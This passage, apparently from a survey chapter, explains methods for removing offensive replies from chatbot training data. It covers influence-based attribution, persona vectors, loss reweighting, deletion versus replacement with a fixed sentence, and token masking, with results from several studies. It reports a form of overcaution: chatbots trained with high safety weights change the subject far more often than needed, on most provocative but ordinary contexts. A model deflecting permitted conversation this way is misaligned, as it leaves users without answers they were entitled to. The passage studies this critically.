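| Unfiltered | 100% | 15.9% | not reported |
| Without flagged authors | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Without flagged examples | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Filtering by author discarded more than twice as much data as filtering individual replies, and left the chatbot with nearly twice the rate of flagged replies. Someone who insults people in ten of a hundred posts stays in the corpus, insults included, while someone just above the limit loses dozens of harmless posts. Xu and colleagues concluded that many usually inoffensive authors sometimes use toxic language. The difference in flagged replies disappeared after both chatbots had trained further on polite conversations, but a developer without such data would still see it. The author's record may work better alongside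 the classifier's score for each reply, a combination that Xu and colleagues suggest but did not try.

A forum's name can also label its posts without human annotation, though mainly by subject. Xu and colleagues used lists of Reddit forums about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content to train a classifier of sensitive topics. They tested it on 1,811 examples from conversations in which crowdworkers discussed an assigned topic. F1 was 88 for politics and 76 for medical advice but only 45 for sexual content and relationships, where the classifier missed two thirds of the examples. The researchers suspect that people on the sexual forums talk differently from two strangers discussing relationships.

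A sensitive subject is a poor sign of an offensive reply, since the ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the examples on sensitive subjects. Removing offensive forums from the training data doesn't guarantee a polite chatbot either. DialoGPT was trained after such forums were removed, yet about a fifth of its replies to Reddit contexts were flagged in Xu and colleagues' tests. The rate fell to 10.0% when the model had to write at least 20 tokens, so reply length also mattered.

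Users can also report bad replies while they talk to the chatbot. Reports require little work from the developer, but they miss replies that no user objects to. A user who makes a racist remark and gets the reply "I agree" is unlikely to complain. Hostile users may also report good replies. Reports flag the chatbot's replies rather than its training data, so the developer still has to find the training examples that led to them.

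### Tracing unsafe outputs to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. It starts from the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise the loss fastest. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way. If a training example and an unsafe output have similar gradients, a training step on the example makes both more probable.

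The classical version is the influence function. For a training example $z$ and an unsafe output $q$, with $\ell$ now standing for the negative log-likelihood, it can be written as

$$I(z, q) = \nabla_\theta \ell(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

The matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It is far too large to invert exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, left it out and used the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

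$$\text{Inf}(z, D_{\text{target}}) = \eta \cos\big(\nabla \ell(D_{\text{target}}; \theta), \nabla \ell(z; \theta)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{target}}$ is a small set of unsafe examples and $\eta$ is the average learning rate. The developer ranks the training examples by this score and removes those at the top.

Most tokens in a long unsafe output are harmless, and the gradient sums contributions from all of them, so the few unsafe tokens have little effect on it. Pan and colleagues therefore screened the training data with Llama Guard 3, checked its candidates by hand (never more than 200), and used the small set of confirmed unsafe examples as the target. For short outputs, they used the model's own unsafe answers. Insults on forums are often short, so harmless tokens may be less of a problem there.

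To test the method, they hid 97 unsafe exchanges from ToxicChat in more than 41,000 harmless ones, along with 127 examples in which the assistant answered an unsafe prompt safely. They did the same with 65 unsafe exchanges from XSTest-Response, a set of answers to safety test prompts. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of unsafe examples, which is around 0.002 here. On ToxicChat, attribution scored 0.52 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.45 for WildGuard and 0.30 for Llama Guard 3. On XSTest-Response, it scored 0.74, behind both guard models.

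The researchers then removed the 100 examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the chatbot, and gave it unsafe prompts it had not seen. The table shows how often the retrained chatbot gave an unsafe answer.

| Filter | Llama 3, ToxicChat | Llama 3, XSTest | Gemma 2, ToxicChat | Gemma 2, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 50% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.0% | 50% | 90.0% | 30% |
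| WildGuard | 90.0% | 15% | 80.0% | 20% |
| Attribution | 86.7% | 5% | 66.7% | 15% |

Attribution did best in all four settings, but the tests used only 30 prompts from ToxicChat and 20 from XSTest. The 5% and 15% in the second column represent one and three unsafe answers out of 20. The gap between attribution and Llama Guard was larger on XSTest with Llama 3. Both methods found 57 unsafe examples among their top 100, but the model retrained using attribution gave one unsafe answer, while the model retrained using Llama Guard gave ten. Attribution may have picked the examples that did the most damage, as Pan and colleagues argue. Llama Guard may also have removed more of the safe answers that taught the model to refuse.

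Attribution also handles safe answers to unsafe prompts poorly. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, first with no refusals of toxic prompts among the ordinary examples and then with some included. The AUPRC scores below are averages over three sources of unsafe data, and the last two rows use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
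|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |

LESS, the method on which Pan and colleagues based their score, mistook many refusals for unsafe examples because the two were similar in style. A method that compares the model's internal activations was almost perfect in the easy test but made the same mistake in the harder one. A dialogue corpus with good answers to abuse is much closer to the harder test, and those answers are the ones a developer most wants to keep. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports an AUPRC of nearly 1 for a related method that had to find 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones. The clean examples came at random from a set of ordinary instructions, so that result is comparable to the one from the easy test.

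Attribution can also find the harmful part of a longer text. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary influence functions on a billion tokens of web text. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered the retrained model's toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Documents full of common words and punctuation often received the highest influence scores.

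They then subtracted each token's influence on harmless outputs from its influence on toxic ones, and selected at most 2% of all tokens. They kept these tokens in the data but reversed their role in training. If $T$ is the set of selected positions in a text $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The second sum makes the selected tokens less probable. To measure the effect, Coalson and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest Detoxify score for each prompt, and averaged those scores. For a model with a billion parameters, the new loss lowered the average from 0.585 to 0.118, while filtering out documents that Detoxify scored above 0.25 lowered it to 0.375. They had also used Detoxify to choose the toxic examples that guided the method, but the order was the same with a different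 classifier (0.548 unfiltered, 0.404 with filtering and 0.245 with the new loss).

The other models were trained without the flagged text, while this one was trained with a penalty on it, so the comparison doesn't show that influence scores find toxic text better than Detoxify does. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With dialogue data, it would discourage insults without teaching the chatbot what to say instead.

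### Scoring replies by what they look like inside the model

As a language model reads a reply, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in these activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find such a direction from a written description of the trait. The developer collects activations from text that shows the trait and from text that doesn't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, $v$, is called a persona vector.

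Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and also used them to find training data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Their score, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set it out, compares the recorded response $r$ with the response $r'$ that the model would currently give in the same context $c$:

$$s(c, r) = v^\top \big[a(c, r) - a(c, r')\big]$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. A high score means that the recorded reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply, so training on it should push the model that way. Because both terms have the same context, the subtraction should also cancel part of the effect of an abusive user turn, which misled Detoxify on DiaSafety. But the score depends on the model. If the chatbot would already answer with an insult of its own, an equally rude training reply scores close to zero.

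Kowal and colleagues showed that this score is a simplified influence function. They replaced the unsafe output in the influence formula with the strength of the trait along $v$. They then dropped the Hessian and the terms that link activations to parameters, leaving $v$ multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The difference between the two replies approximates that gradient. Their vector filter needs even less compute because it scores only the recorded reply, as $v^\top a(c, r)$.

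The simplifications save a lot of time. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the difference score 142 and ordinary influence functions 1,161, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. At those rates, a million replies would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days, respectively.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written assistant conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. It also raised its "evil" score, which an LLM judge gave on a scale from 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, 67, and an evil score of 0.8. This is the most encouraging result for conversations written by people, but all three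 evil scores are very low, and training on so little data may alone have changed the model less.

The methods that need less compute did worse when the bad examples looked unlike the trait. In another experiment, half the training examples contained mistakes in school mathematics, and training on such mistakes can make a model behave badly elsewhere. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find these examples, while methods that used gradients did better. Offensive replies should be easier to find because they show the trait openly. For the same reason, an ordinary classifier can often find them without access to the model's internals. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) says that, in its experiments, training guided by activations was not expected to beat training guided by a toxicity classifier, since toxicity is easy to detect in the output.

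### Lowering a reply's weight

A developer can also keep every reply in the corpus but give doubtful ones less weight, so that the model still learns something from replies that were wrongly suspected. In the earlier example of seven friendly replies and three insults, giving each insult a weight of 0.37 would lower the probability of an insult from 0.3 to $3 \times 0.37 / (7 + 3 \times 0.37)$, or about 0.14.

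Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, set such weights during training, using the loss itself as the warning sign. They group examples by how many turns the conversation has run, because later turns are harder to predict. For each group $b$ they keep a running mean $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of the loss. An example with loss $\ell$ counts as unreliable if $\ell$ exceeds $\tau_b = \mu_b + \sigma_b$, and its weight is then

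$$w = \max\left(\epsilon, \exp\left(-\frac{\ell - \tau_b}{\tau_b}\right)\right)$$

If the running mean of the loss is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, and an example with a loss of 5.0 gets a weight of 0.37. The floor $\epsilon$ keeps the weight from falling close to zero. Unreliable examples don't enter the running mean, so a run of bad data can't raise the threshold. The method doesn't need a label for each reply, but Du and colleagues start it on 640 high-quality dialogues to set the first averages.

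*ReSURE* trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on several chat datasets and had GPT-4 score its answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Ordinary training on OpenAssistant lowered the score from 7.13 to 6.20, while the paper's method raised it to 7.26. On ChatAlpaca, the method scored 7.29, against 7.15 for ordinary training after a quality filter. Combining the method with the filter gave 7.58, so lowering weights can supplement filtering as well as replace it.

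The weights account for only part of the improvement, however. On ChatAlpaca, ordinary training scored 6.97, and Du and colleagues' method scored 7.19 with the weighting switched off and everything else kept. The weights contributed about a third of the method's gain over ordinary training, and less than a tenth on a harder version of the test.

None of these experiments measured offence, and there is good reason to doubt that loss would detect it. A common insult is easy to predict, especially for a model trained on Reddit, so it gets a low loss and keeps its full weight in training, whereas a thoughtful answer to abuse is rarer and may lose weight. Du and colleagues warn that their method could leave minority styles underrepresented, as biased toxicity filters already do.

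### Costs and evidence

| Method | Safety labels | Extra computing | Evidence on offensive dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed labels | About 170,000 human labels in Xu and colleagues' test | Label the corpus, train a second classifier | Direct: no average gain |
| Author's record | Those of an existing classifier | Run the classifier once | Direct: worse than filtering single examples |
| Gradient similarity | Up to 200 candidates to check by hand | A gradient for every example | Related: harmful answers by assistants |
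| Token-level influence | Detoxify's labels for 10,000 texts | 7.5 to 145 GPU-hours per billion tokens | None: web text |
| Persona vectors | A description of the trait | About 1 to 2.5 minutes per 1,000 examples | Related: assistant chats, 2% to 3% toxic |
| *ReSURE* | None, but 640 good dialogues | Very little | None: general quality |

Several of these methods need less new labelling because they use tools built from existing labels. The author filter depends on a safety classifier, Pan and colleagues began with Llama Guard, and Coalson and colleagues relied on Detoxify. If one of those tools regularly flags a harmless dialect, the method that uses it can make the same mistake. Liang and colleagues' clustering method avoids this because it doesn't use safety labels to pick out bad replies.

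On present evidence, a guard model is the better choice for finding open insults. It needs no new labels, and Jiao and colleagues found that it can distinguish a refusal from the abusive message it responds to. Attribution is more useful when no existing classifier covers the problem. Pan and colleagues hid 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation. Attribution found them with an AUPRC of 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.09 for a general text-similarity tool.

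Removing the top 100 examples had a mixed effect on the retrained models. Before filtering, both models recognised male physicians as physicians more often than female ones, by 16 percentage points for Llama 3 and 8 for Gemma 2. Afterwards the gap was 14 points for Llama and 2 for Gemma. But filtering with the similarity tool widened Llama's gap to 28 points, so a developer who uses such a weak signal should retrain and test the chatbot before trusting the cleaned data.

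## Deleting flagged replies or replacing them with a fixed sentence

Once a detector has flagged the offensive replies in a corpus, a developer can easily delete them or replace each one with a fixed sentence. Xu and colleagues tried both methods on the same Reddit data and measured how each affected the chatbot's ordinary conversation and its offensive replies.

### The two procedures

Both procedures need a safety classifier, but only while the developer is preparing the data. For each training example:

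1. Run the classifier on the context and on the reply. (For replacement, Xu and colleagues checked only the last message of the context.)
2. If it flags neither, keep the example as it is.
3. If it flags either one, delete the whole example, or keep the context and make the fixed sentence the new reply.
4. Train the chatbot on the result with the usual likelihood loss.

Xu and colleagues used two kinds of fixed sentence. One is an apology that begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanks the user for talking. The other is a change of subject, which suggests a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. They illustrate the procedures with four training examples:

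| Context | Original reply | After deletion | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting | The speaker is spending time with four sisters | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A rude remark that a man is ugly | "So are you!" | Example removed | Offer to talk about paddleboarding |
| A question about two cats' names | The names, and the shelter they came from | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" | "I accept that I hate you too." | Example removed | Offer to talk about Party City, a chain of shops |

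Step 3 applies even if only the context or only the reply is offensive. When someone answers an insult calmly, both deletion and replacement remove the calm answer from the training data. When someone answers a harmless question with an insult, replacement trains the chatbot to change the subject when nothing in the context gives it a reason to.

Offensive forums produce a lot of flagged examples, so a model trained on all the replacements would spend much of its training on one kind of sentence. Xu and colleagues therefore drew replaced and unchanged examples at different rates. Let $A$ be the set of unchanged examples, $B$ the set of contexts that received a fixed sentence $s$, and $q$ the probability of drawing from $B$. The loss is then

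$$L(\theta) = -(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,r) \in A}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid c)\big] - q\,\mathbb{E}_{c \in B}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid c)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a set. The developer controls $q$ by setting a "safety weight". If $q$ is zero, the fixed sentence never appears in training and the method amounts to deletion.

### Results for a small chatbot

Xu and colleagues first trained chatbots with 400 million parameters from scratch. For the replacement version, they replaced the reply with a change of subject in half of the flagged examples and discarded the other half. If the classifier flagged 30% of the data, as it did for deletion, about 18% of the remaining examples ended in a change of subject.

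They measured safety on Reddit contexts and conversational quality on ConvAI2, the polite crowdsourced chats. One measure of quality was perplexity, which is low when the model gives the human replies a high probability:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the human replies. The other measure was F1, here meaning the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the human reply.

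| Training data | Flagged replies | Replies with a listed word | Perplexity | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% | 4.3% | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| Flagged authors deleted, 30% of data kept | 11.1% | 1.8% | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Flagged examples deleted, 70% kept | 5.8% | 1.1% | 17.2 | 0.154 |
| Half of flagged examples replaced, half deleted | 0.05% | 0.1% | 18.2 | 0.072 |

Deletion barely lowered either measure of quality, even when it removed 70% of the data. Reddit supplied 1.5 billion examples, probably more than such a small model needed. Deletion might do more noticeable harm with less data or a larger model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of web pages and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on four of the filtered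 versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample after many passes over it. The filters removed pages for reasons such as repetition or not being in English, so the results are not evidence about safety. They do suggest that deleting text does more harm when the model is large and has little other data to learn from.

Replacement left about one flagged reply in 2,000, but it halved the word overlap because the chatbot changed the subject far too often. Perplexity rose only slightly. The earlier example of one context with ten replies helps explain how overlap could fall so far while perplexity barely changed. If the seven friendly replies are all worded differently and the same apology replaces the three insults, the model learns to give the apology a probability of 0.3 and each friendly reply 0.1. BlenderBot chose its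 replies by beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence instead of drawing one at random. It would therefore pick the apology every time, although 70% of the training replies were friendly.

This hardly affects perplexity. Each friendly reply would have a probability of 1/7 if the insults were deleted, and replacing them instead lowers it to 1/10, or 0.7 times as much. For a 20-token reply, that raises perplexity by less than 2%. A developer who checks a cleaned corpus by perplexity alone could miss the problem, and also needs to read what the chatbot writes. The change of subject is a little more varied than the apology because it names a random topic, but 1,087 versions of one sentence are still very few compared with what people say to each other.

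### How fine-tuning removes the protection

The second stage of BlenderBot's training, called fine-tuning, used a smaller set of polite crowdsourced conversations. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned their small chatbots on these conversations, and in two cases they mixed in examples whose replies had been replaced.

| First stage | Second stage | Flagged replies | Replies with a listed word | Word overlap (F1) |
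|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples deleted | Polite chat | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.185 |
| Replacement | Polite chat | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.187 |
| Replacement | Polite chat and replaced examples, weight 1 | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.187 |
| Replacement | Polite chat and replaced examples, weight 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.186 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the replacement model went from the lowest rate of flagged replies to the highest, because it lost the change of subject that had been its only protection. The loss in this second stage covers only the new examples, which are polite conversations that don't contain the change of subject. Training on them makes it less probable, and no replaced examples remain to make it more probable again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It also explains why the word overlap recovered from 0.072 to 0.187, since the chatbot no longer overused the change of subject.

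Only 0.5% of the chatbot's replies contained a listed word, so it hadn't gone back to swearing. Most of the flagged replies must have been offensive in ordinary words or been false alarms. It isn't clear why this model's rate was almost twice that of the model trained after deletion, since neither was trained on the original flagged replies.

Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by including replaced examples in the second stage as well. At a weight of 3, the rate fell to 0.2% with no loss of word overlap. But this only works if everyone who trains the model further does the same. They had argued for baked-in safety partly because people who download an open model can leave out a separate classifier. Those same people may accidentally remove the baked-in protection if they fine-tune the model on their own harmless conversations.

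### The safety weight as a dial

For the full-sized BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues mostly skipped the compute-intensive first stage. They fine-tuned the finished chatbot on ordinary conversations mixed with replaced examples. Before this fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 10.0% of the chatbot's replies to Reddit contexts. The table shows how often the classifier flagged its replies to these contexts after fine-tuning with different mixing weights, and how often the chatbot used the fixed sentence.

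| Safety weight | Change of subject: flagged | Change of subject: used | Apology: flagged | Apology: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 50.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 1.4% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 83.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | not tested | not tested |

The apology needs a lower weight than the change of subject to have the same effect, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. The two are otherwise similar. When the chatbot uses either in reply to about half the contexts, the classifier flags around 2% of its replies.

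At higher weights, the chatbot changed the subject far more often for each flagged reply it avoided. At a weight of 0.3, it changed the subject about three times per flagged reply avoided. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 added 17 changes of subject per hundred contexts and avoided only 1.2 flagged replies, or about 14 changes for each one. The chatbot did choose when to change the subject better than chance. If it had done so on a random 66.1% of contexts, the classifier would still have flagged about 3.4% of its replies, almost four times the actual rate. But the classifier flagged the original chatbot's replies to only one Reddit context in ten, so most of the changes of subject were unnecessary.

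Xu and colleagues also trained one large model from scratch with replacements in both stages. The classifier flagged 0.1% of its replies to Reddit contexts, mainly because 97.2% of the replies changed the subject.

Polite users would hardly have noticed this overuse. Even at a weight of 1.5, the fine-tuned chatbot changed the subject on only 0.2% of ConvAI2 contexts, and it never did so in friendly conversations with people in the study. A two-stage model with the same safety classifier changed the subject in 2.6% of its replies in such conversations. Word overlap on ConvAI2 stayed between 0.185 and 0.189 at every weight, for both fixed sentences, so it did not reflect the overuse on Reddit. The developer has to measure how often the fixed sentence appears in the kind of conversation the chatbot will have, including rude ones and heated but legitimate arguments. Xu and colleagues chose a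 weight of 1.5 for their tests with human judges, who preferred the change of subject to the apology.

### Why deletion may leave a model unable to answer abuse

Deletion avoids overuse of a fixed sentence because it adds none to the training data. But it removes offensive contexts along with every reply to them, good or bad. Xu and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on what remains may endorse a user's slur as well as copy it, because dialogue models tend to agree with people more than contradict them.

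The flag rate of 5.8% after deletion is an average over all kinds of Reddit contexts, so it doesn't show how serious this is. A chatbot could respond well to harmless contexts and badly to the rest. Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 study of language models which found that training on cleaned text reduced unprompted toxicity, but certain prompts could still lead the models to produce toxic text.

Part of the weakness comes from Xu and colleagues' rule for what to delete. A developer could instead delete an example only when its reply is flagged, and so keep examples in which someone responds well to an offensive message. The classifier would have to judge each reply in context, because otherwise the developer would also keep replies such as "I agree" after a slur. Xu and colleagues didn't compare this rule with their own, so its effect on a dialogue model is unknown.

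Replacing flagged replies keeps the offensive contexts in the training data but gives them all the same kind of answer. For example, a user who boasts about stealing and one who says something racist both get an invitation to talk about paddleboarding. The chatbot learns to recognise that something is wrong but gets no practice in explaining what it is. It also remained easier to provoke into offensive replies than BlenderBot with a separate classifier.

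### The case for keeping some toxic text

Since 2025, researchers have tested the argument against deletion on general language models, which learn from web pages before they see any chat data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored documents for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these documents. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and finally trained it on school mathematics. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carried out.

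The rate was 38.8% with all the documents included and 43.8% with only those that scored 0, so removing the harmful text made the model slightly worse at refusing. Adding rewritten versions of the milder harmful documents lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refused requests based on the worst documents lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts that explained why such behaviour was wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

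The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small, and the safest documents were a smaller and narrower collection, which may have hurt the model in other ways. But a second experiment had a similar result. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training, then added refusals and rewritten harmful documents. With ordinary methods of choosing the next word, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. The safest models were those that started with safe text alone and had the rewritten material added after 20% or 60% of training.

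The two studies share several researchers, the same model design and much of the same data, so they aren't independent confirmation. They tested requests for harmful help, such as hacking instructions, and a chatbot can learn to refuse those without learning how to answer an insult. Still, both are consistent with Xu and colleagues' concern about deletion, and they suggest that training a chatbot on good responses to harmful material helps more than removing the material.

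*Safety Pretraining* also reports evidence on whether later training makes models forget safe behavior. After instruction tuning, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests, regardless of their pretraining data. After further training on mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, the attack success rate nearly quadrupled for the ordinary model but rose only slightly for the model pretrained on the full set of safety data. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, safe behavior learned in the first stage of training disappeared in the second. One likely reason for the difference is that Maini and colleagues used more varied data. Their rewritten documents alone came to 100 billion tokens, in forms from podcasts to classroom lectures, whereas Xu and colleagues' replacements all followed one pattern. A model that has learned many responses to harmful material may be less likely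 to lose them all at once.

A stronger form of the argument is that toxic text is useful even in its original form. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, reason that a model represents toxicity as a direction in its internal activations. If toxic text is rare in training, that direction overlaps with directions for other things, and a developer who pushes the model away from toxicity will disturb those as well. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of a feature $i$ by its largest similarity to any other feature, where each $v$ is a direction of length 1:

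$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

In a toy model that represented 12 features in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature dropped sharply as the researchers added more examples of it.

They then trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. The later treatments included preference training, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies, and steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on two standard sets of prompts, scored by Perspective API from 0 to 100.

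| Later treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
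| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but after any of the treatments it was the less toxic of the two. Steering helped most when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it helped less at higher shares.

The figures for strong steering overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text much more than the clean model's (a loss of 3.23 against 2.88). It is fairer to compare the strongly steered clean model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model's toxicity was then much lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training result is more convincing, because the 4chan model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts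 was less than half the clean model's, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71).

The argument for keeping toxic text applies only if a treatment such as preference training follows, and then mainly to the large body of general text that a model is trained on first. A developer who trains a model on a dialogue corpus with insults in its replies, then releases it without such treatment, is in the situation shown in the first row, where the toxic text did harm. The 10% figure is also specific to a small model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own by experiment.

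### Masking the offensive words

A model can also read toxic text without learning to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, leave the offensive tokens in the text but take them out of the loss. If $H$ is the set of their positions in a text $x$, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j \notin H} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

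The model still reads the tokens in $H$ and uses them to predict the harmless words that follow. Chatbot training already does this with the context, which the model reads but doesn't learn to produce.

The researchers added toxic Reddit posts to the last four billion tokens of training data for a billion-parameter model that was almost fully trained. The posts made up about 5% of those tokens. A classifier scored each sentence. The model trained with masking became better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, and outperformed a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way. The latter also produced far more toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from those posts didn't improve recognition, so the improvement depended on exposure to the toxic ones. The advantage of masking remained after instruction tuning.

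Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty that makes the most toxic tokens less probable, as Coalson and colleagues did with tokens chosen by influence. This also worked, but the resulting model predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the one trained with masking (a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1). A classifier's mistakes do less harm with masking, because the model only misses a chance to learn how to write the harmless sentences that are wrongly flagged, whereas a penalty trains it to avoid them.

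In a dialogue corpus, masking would keep much of what deletion removes. Suppose one person in a thread asks for help with an internet connection, a second replies "Restart the router, you idiot", and a third objects to the insult. Deletion removes both the advice and the objection, because the insult is in the reply of one training example and in the context of the next. With masking, the chatbot learns to suggest restarting the router without learning to add "you idiot", and it still learns from the objection. But an "I agree" after a slur contains no offensive word, so the developer would have to mask the entire reply, and the chatbot would learn nothing from that example.

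Rathi and Radford tested the same idea as a way to keep models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. They compared deleting whole documents with two ways of filtering tokens: masking the medical tokens or replacing them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than deleting documents did. The difference grew with model size. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the document-filtered model on medical text, and about a seven-thousandth to match the model trained with blanked-out tokens.

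They then trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained after document deletion refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This suggests that removing a subject needn't make a model harder to control, which seems to contradict the studies that favour keeping toxic text.

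Rathi and Radford argue that the two findings are compatible. A model that has never trained on medical terms can refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar words. Toxicity has little vocabulary of its own, so a model will have seen most of the words in an insult in harmless sentences. To respond well, it needs examples from which to learn to recognise how someone is using those words. Their tests support this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another.

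Filtering also misses some unwanted text, whatever unit of text it removes. In their audit of web data, Stranisci and colleagues ran the guard model MD-Judge on 257,210 sentences that all four data filters had passed, and it labelled 2,948 of them toxic or demeaning to a group. *DETER*, a November 2026 study of medical text, follows filtering with training against the removed material. It reports that its largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical articles. With the extra training, this took 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the model's original training data. If offensive language is as easy to relearn, a developer who cleans a corpus once and later adds unfiltered chat logs could lose most of the benefit.

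## What is lost when a reply becomes a template

Suppose the training data for a hotel-booking assistant contains the reply "I found five hotels for you, idiot," given after a database search. A detector flags the reply, and the developer replaces it with a fixed apology. This removes the insult, but also the number of hotels, which the user needs. Liang and colleagues call this the information-missing problem.

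### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory gives the loss an exact meaning. If $p(r)$ is the share of replies in a dataset that are worded exactly as $r$, the entropy of the replies is

$$H(R) = -\sum_r p(r) \log_2 p(r)$$

Entropy is high when the replies vary a lot and zero when they are all the same. The information that replies $R$ share with their contexts $C$ is

$$I(C;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid C)$$

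where $H(R \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the reply that remains for someone who knows the context. It can't be negative, so replies never share more information with their contexts than their own entropy. A constant reply has zero entropy and therefore shares nothing.

In the hotel example, suppose the context includes the search result, and a search is equally likely to find any number of hotels from one to eight. A reply that gives the number carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about the search. "I found five hotels for you" keeps all 3 bits, while the apology keeps none.

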